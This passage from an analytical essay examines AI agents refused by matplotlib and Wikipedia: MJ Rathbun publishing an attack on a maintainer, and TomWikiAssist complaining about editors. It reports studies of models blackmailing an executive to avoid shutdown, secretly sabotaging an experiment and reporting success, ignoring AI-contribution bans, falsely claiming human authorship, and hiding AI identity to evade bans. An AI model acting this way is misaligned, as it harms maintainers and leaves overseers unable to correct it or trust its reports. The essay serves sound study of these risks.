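| Copy saved in November 2025 | Don't post AI output as comments; understand and explain the change; add value of your own | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Quoted on 23 February 2026 | The same as in November | May not post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests | Not mentioned in the AI rules |
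| Later version | Take responsibility; verify the output; don't attempt what you couldn't solve without AI | May not interact with the project directly | Maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests |

The early wording in Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* was little more than advice. By November 2025, Matplotlib had added a discretionary rule giving it the right to "rigorously reject seemingly AI generated low-value contributions".

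By 23 February, the guide also contained a ban on agents. Golin (2026) quoted it that day in a message proposing that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt matplotlib's rules almost word for word. Under the added paragraph, posting AI-generated content "via automated tooling such as bots or agents" is "strictly forbidden", and the project may ban users who do so or report them to GitHub.

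It is unclear whether matplotlib added this paragraph before or after 10 February. If the paragraph was already there, a categorical rule in the guide covered the agent's pull request, and Shambaugh could have refused it by quoting one sentence. Otherwise, the guide supported the refusal less directly. Under the November text, contributors should understand their changes and explain why they are right, which fits Shambaugh's description of a human-in-the-loop policy. But that text is written for people who use AI "as an aid", and an agent or its operator could have argued that it did not exclude agents altogether.

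In either case, the decision to reserve this issue for people came from the project's discussion. The November guide invites newcomers to choose a good first issue and makes no exception for AI. Shambaugh told the agent that the comments on the issue explained why the project would not accept its work. The agent had evidently read at least part of the issue, since it copied the benchmarks.

The current text closes both gaps. Matplotlib now lists "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" among the unacceptable uses of AI. The February paragraph covered AI-generated content that an agent posts, while this one covers anything an agent does in the project, including opening an issue or leaving a comment. The guide also explains that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues, because those issues exist to bring in newcomers with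 a genuine interest in matplotlib. A maintainer in Shambaugh's position could now link to a published rule for each part of the refusal.

Maintainers still have to use some judgement, since they reject "low-value contributions that we believe are AI generated". The pull request template now also has a section where contributors must say whether and how they used AI.

The NuttX discussion shows how such a rule can become discretionary again. One participant found the paragraph on agents too strict, because people who write code themselves might use AI to describe it in English, and having an agent submit the work was "a next natural step". The proposed alternative was to warn that automated contributions can be of low value and that users who post them can be banned. A NuttX maintainer would then have had to judge each agent's work before refusing it. Golin rejected the alternative, arguing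 that the rest of the policy already allowed help with English and that a pull request a bot creates and submits has no human in the loop.

### What the operator had set up

The person who ran MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between several AI models. The operator apologized to Shambaugh and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, The Decoder reports.

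The operator also released the agent's configuration, which described the agent as a programming "God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". One passage contained only two limits, not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, followed by the words "everything else is fair game".

None of these lines is an instruction to attack anyone, but they make it less surprising that the agent responded to a refusal by arguing about rights instead of looking for another issue. The operator could not say when some of the lines were added to the file, but assumed that some of the text had changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

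Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh tried to work out from GitHub records how independent the agent was, and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The records show that no person was doing all this work by hand. They don't establish who had the idea for the post, because an operator could have sent the agent one instruction during those first 8 hours without interrupting its activity. Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as the agent.

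Those odds affect what the case can show about written rules. If the agent acted on its own, Shambaugh's one-sentence refusal was input to a language model that had been instructed not to back down. If the operator directed it, a person learned that a rule had excluded the agent's work and chose to use the agent to attack the reviewer, and the rule would have failed to protect the reviewer from a human being.

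In a later comment, the agent wrote that after the incident it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that models process and users pay for). It also wrote that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh warned against relying on such a confused comment. If the agent did receive this guidance, the operator could try to restrain it by typing one line, while the maintainers had no way to contact the operator.

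### Whom readers blamed

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Readers who had seen Shambaugh's account or the full GitHub thread generally did not side with the agent.

This is Scott Shambaugh's impression of comments about himself, and people who click on different links may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who read the agent's post saw a claim that Shambaugh had rejected good code out of insecurity, while people who read the thread learned that the project kept such issues for beginners. For example, one commenter under Shambaugh's first post thought the agent seemed to be right. Two others replied that the pull request gave the missing context, and one of them explained that the project leaves such issues open as "training wheels"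 for new contributors.

So the rule may well have protected Shambaugh among people who knew about it, but it could not protect him among those who had read only the agent's version, and the agent chose what to leave out. Shambaugh does not call readers foolish for believing it, since the post was emotionally compelling and nobody can check every claim they read.

He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger, and he had removed his personal information from data broker sites. He also had several free hours on the day of the attack to write his own account. A maintainer with the same rule but without these advantages might have fared much worse.

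The technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that AI had invented and the article attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologized. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance specialists, Shambaugh told his story "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

At least one small project, Amsterdam, changed its rules because of the case, in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* (CoC stands for code of conduct). The project now requires "identifiable human participants" to submit all contributions and accept full responsibility for them, so a maintainer who is attacked would at least know whom to contact. It still accepts AI-generated work if the contributor can explain it.

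### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but running a bot there requires prior approval from other editors. The agent TomWikiAssist, or Tom, did not have that approval. It began editing in the first week of March, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. FeedBagel's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent After Autonomous Editing and Public Complaints* reports that Jacobs had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting.

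Tom wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. After several had appeared, a volunteer editor called SecretSpectre noticed the account and contacted it. ForkLog reports that the agent immediately admitted it was an AI. SecretSpectre told other editors, and one of them, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account under the rule against unregistered bots.

The block had no end date. Gizmodo notes that editors discussed how to handle the account at some length on its talk page, the public page where editors exchange messages. The decision was therefore less automatic than one might expect from the rule, even though no one disputed the facts that mattered, that Tom was a bot and had not been approved.

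Some reports connect the block with the English Wikipedia's ban on using large language models to write articles, which it adopted on 20 March with exceptions for copy-editing and translation. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* presents the block in its headline as enforcement of that ban. But on 12 March Tom had already written about being blocked, so the block came at least eight days before the ban. The editors had relied on the older rule about bots, which applies whether or not a bot uses AI.

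Outlets also disagree about how many editors voted for the new ban. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* reports a vote of 40 to 2. Wikipedia decides such proposals by weighing the arguments in a public discussion, not just by counting votes, so people can arrive at different totals. Support was overwhelming in any case, and the result did not affect Tom's block.

In its 12 March post, the agent acknowledged that the block followed Wikipedia's policies. "I hadn't filed for approval," it wrote. But it objected to how editors had treated it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's complaint that it "got interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. The agent also accused editors of "uncivil behavior".

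Malwarebytes reports that the agent followed its own rule of waiting 48 hours to calm down before posting. It wrote on its blog and on Moltbook, and also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

One of the agent's complaints was about something more serious than rudeness. An editor had tried and failed to disable it, and the agent described the attempt in its posts. The rule on unapproved bots allowed editors to block the account, but this editor chose to go further and try to interfere with the software behind it, so a complaint about the attempt had to be about the editor rather than the rule.

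The block also forced Tom to publish its complaints elsewhere. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had been able to post a link to its attack in the thread where the maintainers were working. The block spared Wikipedia's editors further argument on the talk page, but Tom still wrote about them in its posts.

Jacobs said he might have suggested that Tom write about the episode, according to Particle.news. If he did, the decision to complain in public was partly his, and the agent chose what to complain about.

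### Comparing the two cases

| | Matplotlib, February 2026 | Wikipedia, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule cited | The issue was for human contributors; afterwards, the project's AI policy | Bots need approval |
| What the refusal did | Closed one pull request | Stopped all editing by the account |
| Who was named | Scott Shambaugh | Editors who had dealt with the agent |
| What the complaint was about | The decision, and Shambaugh's supposed motives for it | How editors had questioned and treated the agent |
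| What the agent conceded | Nothing at first; later it apologized for its behaviour | That it had no approval and the block followed policy |
| Time before the complaint | Within two hours of submitting the code | At least 48 hours |
| Operator's part | Denies ordering or reading the post | May have suggested writing about the episode |

Supporters of written rules could find encouragement in this comparison. Wikipedia's rule was formal, predated the dispute, and used a criterion that anyone could check, and the agent accepted it. Matplotlib's closing comment relied on a discussion of a single issue, and the agent treated the result as one man's prejudice. The Wikipedia agent's operator could also have applied for approval, whereas Matplotlib wanted a human contributor, which an agent can't become. Either difference might explain why only the Wikipedia agent conceded the point.

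But two cases can't show that the wording of a refusal, or the kind of rule behind it, caused the difference. The agents had different instructions and operators, and probably ran on different models. MJ Rathbun's configuration included an instruction not to stand down, while Tom's made it wait two days. Those instructions alone could explain much of the difference in tone. If the operators had swapped configurations, the Wikipedia editors might have faced the harsher attack under the same rule.

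The events after each refusal also differed. Shambaugh closed the pull request with a single comment, so the agent had little to criticize except the decision. Wikipedia's editors questioned Tom and discussed it at length, and one tried to disable it, so it could also complain about much of what they did. A model asked to write about the episode would have found the editors' conduct in its records whatever rule they had cited.

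The contrast in the table could also be due to chance, because the same model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. Suppose the wording has no effect, and every refused agent that complains has a 50% chance of attacking the decision itself. Two such agents will differ on this point half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the chance is 20%, they will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters, even before considering the other differences.

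The cases also can't show whether agents respond more mildly to "our policy does not accept this" than to "I don't think this is worth merging", because both sets of volunteers relied on a rule. They do show that a rule doesn't guarantee a mild response. In both cases the agent knew the reason for the refusal and still published complaints about the people involved. Tom did so while agreeing that the rule supported them.

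### Refusals that drew no reaction

The Matplotlib and Wikipedia incidents became famous because the agents' responses were unusual. An agent that moves on to another project after a refusal leaves only a closed pull request, which no news site will report. To estimate how often a refusal leads to an attack, someone would have to count those cases too.

The closest thing to such a count is the study of AI slop by Raskin and colleagues, in which authors protested in about 4% of cases. The study covers people who used AI as well as agents, so it can't give a rate for agents alone, but it suggests that such refusals usually get no response.

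MJ Rathbun's history would make a better comparison. The agent kept sending code to other projects after February, and Shambaugh has published a record of its GitHub activity around the time of the incident. Anyone could look through its pull requests for other refusals, note which cited a rule, and check whether the agent answered, complained or moved on. The operator would be the same throughout and the agent's instructions largely the same, although the operator kept switching models and may have told it to stop arguing. This would still be an observational study of a single agent, but it would include the refusals that nobody wrote about.

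## Whether a fixed rule gives agents less reason to press a reviewer

The matplotlib and Wikipedia cases don't show whether agents press reviewers less when a refusal is based on a rule. The best reason to expect that they do comes from the theory of bargaining between people.

### The advantage of being unable to agree

The economist Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that negotiators can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, but the buyer's negotiator may pay only $16,000. The directors who set that limit can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can't get a higher price by arguing with the negotiator and has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

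Schelling applies the same reasoning to threats. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who don't dare to pay, even though the law looks cruel to the victims. The secret ballot protects voters in another way. They can't prove how they voted, so anyone who threatens them can't tell whether the threat worked.

A maintainer who has no power to accept AI-generated code is like a negotiator who has no authority to make concessions. An agent that offers a better benchmark or threatens to publish an attack on the maintainer might get its patch merged if the maintainer is free to decide, but neither tactic will work if the maintainer has no power to accept it.

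Schelling mentions one exception, which is that the seller might be angry enough to withhold the house "in sheer spite". A limit on what the negotiator can offer removes the hope of a better deal, but the seller may still want to hurt the buyer.

### What a submitter gains by pressing

The argument fits into a simple formula:

gain from pressing = (rise in the chance of acceptance × value of acceptance) + value of retaliation for its own sake − cost

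Retaliation can have value in this sense even for an agent without feelings. The agent may have instructions to fight censorship, for example, or its operator may enjoy the attention. The formula assumes only that the agent tends to do more of what serves its goals, not that it calculates anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acceptance is worth 100 units. A person who presses a reviewer loses 10 units in time and reputation, but an agent loses only 0.1, because it can write and publish a post in minutes. Pressing raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points under a discretionary rule, by 1 point under a categorical rule that maintainers occasionally waive, and by nothing under a categorical rule they never waive.

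| Submitter | Discretionary rule | Categorical rule, rare waivers | Categorical rule, no waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (retaliation worth 2, cost 10) | +12 | −7 | −8 |
| Agent with no use for retaliation (worth 0, cost 0.1) | +19.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Agent that values retaliation (worth 2, cost 0.1) | +21.9 | +2.9 | +1.9 |

Under the discretionary rule, for example, the person gains 0.20 × 100 + 2 − 10 = 12 by pressing. Either categorical rule turns this into a loss, so the person stops. The agent that doesn't value retaliation stops only if there are no waivers, because pressing subtracts just 0.1 from its gain, and any improvement in its chances greater than 1 in 1,000 outweighs that. The agent that values retaliation gains by pressing under every rule.

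A fixed rule therefore shrinks only the first term, but it can shrink that term a lot. An agent that pursues only a few disputes at a time would then do better to press reviewers at projects with discretionary rules. A project with a fixed rule might therefore gain some protection even if an agent could still benefit a little from pressing its maintainers, though other projects would face more pressure as a result.

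Both sides have to consider how one dispute will affect their reputation in others. An agent that sends code to hundreds of projects might gain if maintainers elsewhere saw what happened to one who refused. But a maintainer who faces hundreds of submitters has a strong reason not to give in to any of them. The maintainer can say, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else", a defence that Schelling calls universally exploited.

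It is unclear whether the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh to get its submission accepted or to retaliate for the refusal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. If that is right, the agent acted because there was still some chance of acceptance, and a firmer rule might have helped. But the agent filed the post under "Counterattack" in its own log, which fits retaliation equally well, and a firmer rule would have done little to prevent retaliation.

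### Agents seldom look for the rule

Schelling's argument works for a contribution rule only if the agent knows the rule and believes it is binding, and if the reviewer cannot waive it.

To meet the first condition, some projects now address agents directly. Hora and colleagues quote the contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Its maintainers tell fully autonomous agents to "STOP" and to update their memory or configuration to remove llama.cpp from their list of targets. An OpenClaw agent keeps its memory in text files, so following that instruction once could prevent every later attempt. DSPy, a Stanford toolkit for building programs out of language models, warns agents that it may permanently ban their accounts. Its guide tells them not to open pull requests and to have their users submit the work.

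Where a project puts such text matters because many coding agents automatically load a file called AGENTS.md when they start work, while a contribution guide affects them only if they open it. llama.cpp uses its AGENTS.md to refuse pull requests that are "fully or predominantly AI-generated".

Agents almost never open a project's AI policy, according to *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). The researchers asked four agents to fix each of 106 real issues from 49 repositories with AI rules. Every agent worked on a private copy of the project and had to produce the code and a pull request description. The agents opened the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting files that load automatically.

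Some of the repositories banned AI contributions. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as complying only if it declined and gave the ban as its reason. They also tested whether reminders helped. The table shows how often each model complied, or withdrew its work after a message that named the ban and asked it to withdraw.

| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
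|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repository as it was | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A reminder to follow the AI policy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The text of the ban | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A message about the ban after finishing | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Placing the ban in a file that loads automatically, as llama.cpp does, made little difference in these tests. The agents were much better at following rules that required them to do something extra. After one message about a missed requirement, they ran the project's tests in at least 90% of cases. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train coding agents to finish tasks and never reward them for stopping.

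The Apache Software Foundation's guidance on writing files for agents points out that telling a person to review does not stop an agent from posting. It favours instructing the agent itself that a named person must approve anything before publication. This is sensible, but Yang and colleagues also tested rules that reserve a step for a person, and in 37 runs no agent left that step to a person unprompted. They conclude that a project that wants to enforce such rules needs a control outside the agent, such as an automatic check that blocks the merge.

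These experiments measure whether agents respect a ban when a user has asked them to fix something. They ended before any maintainer could refuse the work, so they can't show whether the agents would have pressed for a different decision. The samples are also small, so a model that complied in none of 30 runs might still comply up to 11.6% of the time.

An agent's failure to read the policy also matters less after a refusal, because the maintainer can state the rule when closing the pull request. The last row of the table is closest to that situation, and there the agents mostly kept their contributions. Keeping a patch is much less serious than attacking a maintainer, but it suggests that learning of a ban doesn't by itself end an agent's efforts.

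### Rules that a reviewer can bend

Maintainers can usually merge whatever they like, and are held back by their colleagues' disapproval and the precedent they would set. Schelling describes a complete inability to concede, which few maintainers can truthfully claim. An agent can also look for evidence that a rule is flexible. MJ Rathbun searched Shambaugh's merged pull requests within two hours of submitting its own, and a similar search could find every AI-assisted patch a maintainer had accepted.

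Some projects don't claim to be inflexible. LLVM's fixed reply, for example, asks for additional justification, which gives an agent a reason to continue.

Dutta (2024) developed a mathematical model of this partial commitment, in which negotiators can back down from their position but lose something by doing so. How firmly they can commit depends on what they demand. They either agree immediately or make incompatible demands, in which case one of them concedes at a loss after a delay. If projects and submitters behave similarly, a rule that a project can waive only at a loss will lead some submitters to hold out for a waiver.

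A project could make waivers harder to grant by borrowing from the law against paying pirates. For example, it could automatically undo any merge that broke its AI rule and require a vote of all maintainers to allow an exception. A maintainer could then truthfully reply, "I can't accept this on my own."

In another version of Schelling's house example, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. According to Schelling, most commitments of this kind only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". They help if the new person is harder to reach or has less reason to give way.

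### What instructions do to an agent that makes threats

In the best-known experiments on AI systems that threaten people, one named person decided whether the AI would be shut down. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in simulations where each handled a fictional company's email. In the main test, the model learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The researchers ruled out other ways to stop the shutdown by implying that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach.

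Blackmailing Kyle was therefore the most promising way to change the outcome, much as pressing a maintainer is when a rule leaves the decision entirely to them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. In their written reasoning, the models often described blackmail as a way to stop the shutdown. This is evidence that the first term of the formula can drive an agent's behaviour, at least in simulations.

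Anthropic then added explicit instructions, including one not to use people's private affairs as leverage, and Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor. With an instruction not to disclose them, the leak rate fell only from 96% to 75%.

A contribution rule differs from these instructions in two ways. It comes from strangers whose project the agent is visiting, not from the company that runs the model, and it is supposed to make the threat useless rather than forbid it. A more direct test of Schelling's argument would compare the original scenario with one in which Kyle could not cancel the shutdown.

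*From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a follow-up study of 22 models, shows how much the effect of an instruction depends on the model. It ran each version of the scenario 100 times. The table gives blackmail rates for some of the models, with and without an instruction not to endanger people.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
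| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study almost never made threats, even when the instructions allowed any strategy. Anthropic reports that in one experiment, training a model on a small set of conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of such behaviour to zero. If results like these hold in real use, better models could protect reviewers from threats even where a project has no rule.

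That is in some doubt because the new models may have recognized the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in its answers that the scenario was a test. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated.

Operators also choose which model to run and what to tell it. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in 100% of runs when told that all strategies were acceptable, up from 54%. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between several models and written that almost everything was "fair game", which is close to the study's permissive instruction. A maintainer can't control these choices and usually can't learn about them before refusing a pull request.

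### Pressure on the people who write the rule

If a reviewer can't make an exception to a rule, an agent has reason to press whoever can change the rule instead. Succeeding would also gain the agent more than a single exception would, because one rule change admits many submissions.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example plans to submit 50 patches to a project, each with a 40% chance of acceptance if the project allowed AI-generated work. If lobbying raises the chance of a rule change by half a percentage point, it is worth 0.005 × 50 × 0.40 × 100 = 10 units. Pressing a reviewer who rarely grants waivers was worth 1 unit before subtracting the downsides. These numbers are also invented, but the rule-makers remain the better target as long as the agent has enough patches to send. Some agents might leave the lobbying to others, since a rule change would benefit every excluded agent, but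 lobbying takes almost no effort, so they would save little by waiting.

Shambaugh seems to have anticipated such pressure when he asked agents not to lobby matplotlib about its AI policy. In the same reply, he said the maintainers were constantly reassessing the policy and would adapt it as AI improved. This was honest, and it also let every agent that read the page know that the rule could change.

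Lobbying isn't always harmful. Projects discuss their rules in public to get good arguments, and an agent might have one. But maintainers have to read a hundred polite proposals to find out whether any is worth considering, just as they do with patches.

Moving the decision to the rule-makers protects a reviewer from pressure only if the reviewer is not one of them. LLVM is large enough to separate the roles. Its project council approves exceptions as a group, so a reviewer can refer an agent's operator to the council.

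The rule against unapproved bots was not open to argument, but the Wikipedia agent could still accuse the editors of breaking other rules. According to The Wikipedian, it said they had violated Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Its block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing one on its behalf.

### Exceptions and definitions

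LLVM has made one exception to its ban on unsupervised agents, for a bot that helps maintain the configuration files for one of its build systems. The council approved it after a public proposal. Under its policy, LLVM will judge any future exception on whether it would be useful to the project or take up too much of its maintainers' time.

Letting the council approve particular agents gives operators a legitimate way to ask for an exception, and individual reviewers no longer have to decide. But it also brings back the case-by-case judgment that a categorical rule was meant to avoid. The operator of a refused agent can now argue that it is as useful as the approved one, and the council has to decide whether that is true.

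Submitters can also argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. Schelling calls this *casuistry*, which means showing opponents that their commitment doesn't cover the case or that its terms have several meanings. If a policy bans "predominantly" AI-generated code, an agent's operator could rewrite a few functions and claim that most of the work was now human. If it bans agents that work "without human oversight", an operator could claim that glancing at the patch before it went out counted as oversight.

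Reviewers often only suspect that a submission is AI-made, so an agent can succeed by arguing that it isn't. A maintainer who cannot waive the ban may still be able to change the decision that the submission is AI-made, which again gives the agent a reason to press the maintainer. The agent could pose as a human newcomer whom the maintainer had falsely accused, which might win more sympathy than a complaint about discrimination against AI.

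### Hiding instead of arguing

An agent that can't change a ban on AI submissions or persuade a reviewer to make an exception may still be able to avoid the ban by hiding that it is an AI. Suppose a project's maintainers would accept 30% of an agent's patches if they judged them only on quality. If the rule ignores who wrote the code, the agent gains nothing by hiding. A ban lowers the acceptance rate to zero for an openly labelled agent but leaves it at 30% for one that nobody detects.

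Wikipedia's editors dealt with two suspected agents in March 2026. One, TomWikiAssist, admitted to being an AI and volunteered the name of its alleged operator. On 19 March, editors reported the other, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles. According to The Wikipedian, the account connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes, and ignored warnings. It then became inactive, and Wikipedia blocked it.

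Nobody has shown that HermeneuticMind hid because of Wikipedia's rules. Its operator may have had other reasons, or the account may not have been an agent. But if a project's rules lead agents to hide, its editors could lose the chance to question them. Editors could ask TomWikiAssist what it was for and received a long answer, but with HermeneuticMind they had nobody to talk to. HermeneuticMind also caused them less trouble, since there was no public complaint.

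Agents sometimes misreport who made their work even when nobody has pressed them to hide it. Yang and colleagues found that some ticked a box in a project's pull request form to say that the work was purely human. Others disclosed that they were AI but named the wrong company, so work by GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek was credited to Claude. A project that relies on disclosure to apply its ban will miss the first group.

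A simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows how an agent can respond to a decision it can't reopen. A model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to a planned experiment. The project lead tells it that the decision is final and removes its permission to post in the channel where the team discusses decisions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that its colleagues would restart the experiment if it cancelled it openly. It secretly replaced a file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to run but did nothing, and reported success.

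Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Only one of the other 11 models tested hid its interference, and only once, but several often interfered openly. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario partly to bring out such behaviour in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also mentioned in 12 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the models in the simulation could get the result they wanted without the other side's agreement, which Schelling's house seller cannot do. For a refused coding agent, the nearest equivalent is to submit the same patch from a new account.

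### What refusing ransoms has achieved

Governments have tried a version of Schelling's advice on kidnappers. Since 1973, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. Its supporters mainly argue that kidnappers will stop taking Americans if they gain nothing by it, though the policy also has other aims, such as denying terrorists money.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives three reasons why such a policy may fail to deter kidnappers. They may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. A contribution rule also has to be known and believed. Belief is hard to maintain. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran for its help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers who want publicity don't need to care about the policy, because they get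 publicity whatever the government does. An agent that attacks a reviewer also gets readers whether or not the project gives in.

The evidence on whether the policy works is mixed. Jenkins counts 356 Americans among the victims of terrorist kidnappings between 1970 and 2016, more than any other foreign nationality he compares. Britain, which also refuses concessions, came second with 149. France and Germany, which many people believe pay ransoms, had 143 and 108. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage since 2001.

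These totals are weak evidence against the policy because they depend on how many people from each country live or travel where kidnappers operate. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler instead grouped countries by how often they made concessions and tracked kidnappings over time. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

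Paying ransoms may encourage kidnappers even if refusing doesn't stop them, and Jenkins considers the evidence that paying encourages them stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them. If the same is true for projects, giving in to an agent's attack could encourage more attacks, since other agents and operators can read about it, even if refusing does little to deter them.

A firm policy, such as refusing to pay ransom, can also hurt the person caught between the two sides. New America reports that al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of the eight Americans. A maintainer who upholds a rule faces nothing comparable to a hostage's danger, but similarly endures the attack while any benefit goes to colleagues whom other agents leave alone.

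Kidnappers also changed targets when Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s. Urban guerrillas turned to companies, which paid, and the guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. This resembles agents shifting pressure from reviewers to rule-makers, except that the companies had not made the government's rule and could not change it.

The comparison has limits. Kidnapping takes planning, people and a willingness to risk prison, so removing the ransom can make it not worth doing. An agent can publish a post with almost no effort or risk, so even a very small chance of success may be enough. Kidnappers can also offer to release their hostage. An agent that threatens to publish an attack can similarly offer to withhold it, but one that has already published it, as MJ Rathbun had, can offer only to take it down.

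Jenkins finds that kidnappings decline where police catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely, and that this matters more than any policy on concessions. Punishment increases what kidnappers risk by pressing their demands, but a contribution rule doesn't change what an agent risks by pressing a reviewer. Any punishment for an AI agent's conduct would have to fall on its operator, and matplotlib's maintainers did not know who was running MJ Rathbun.
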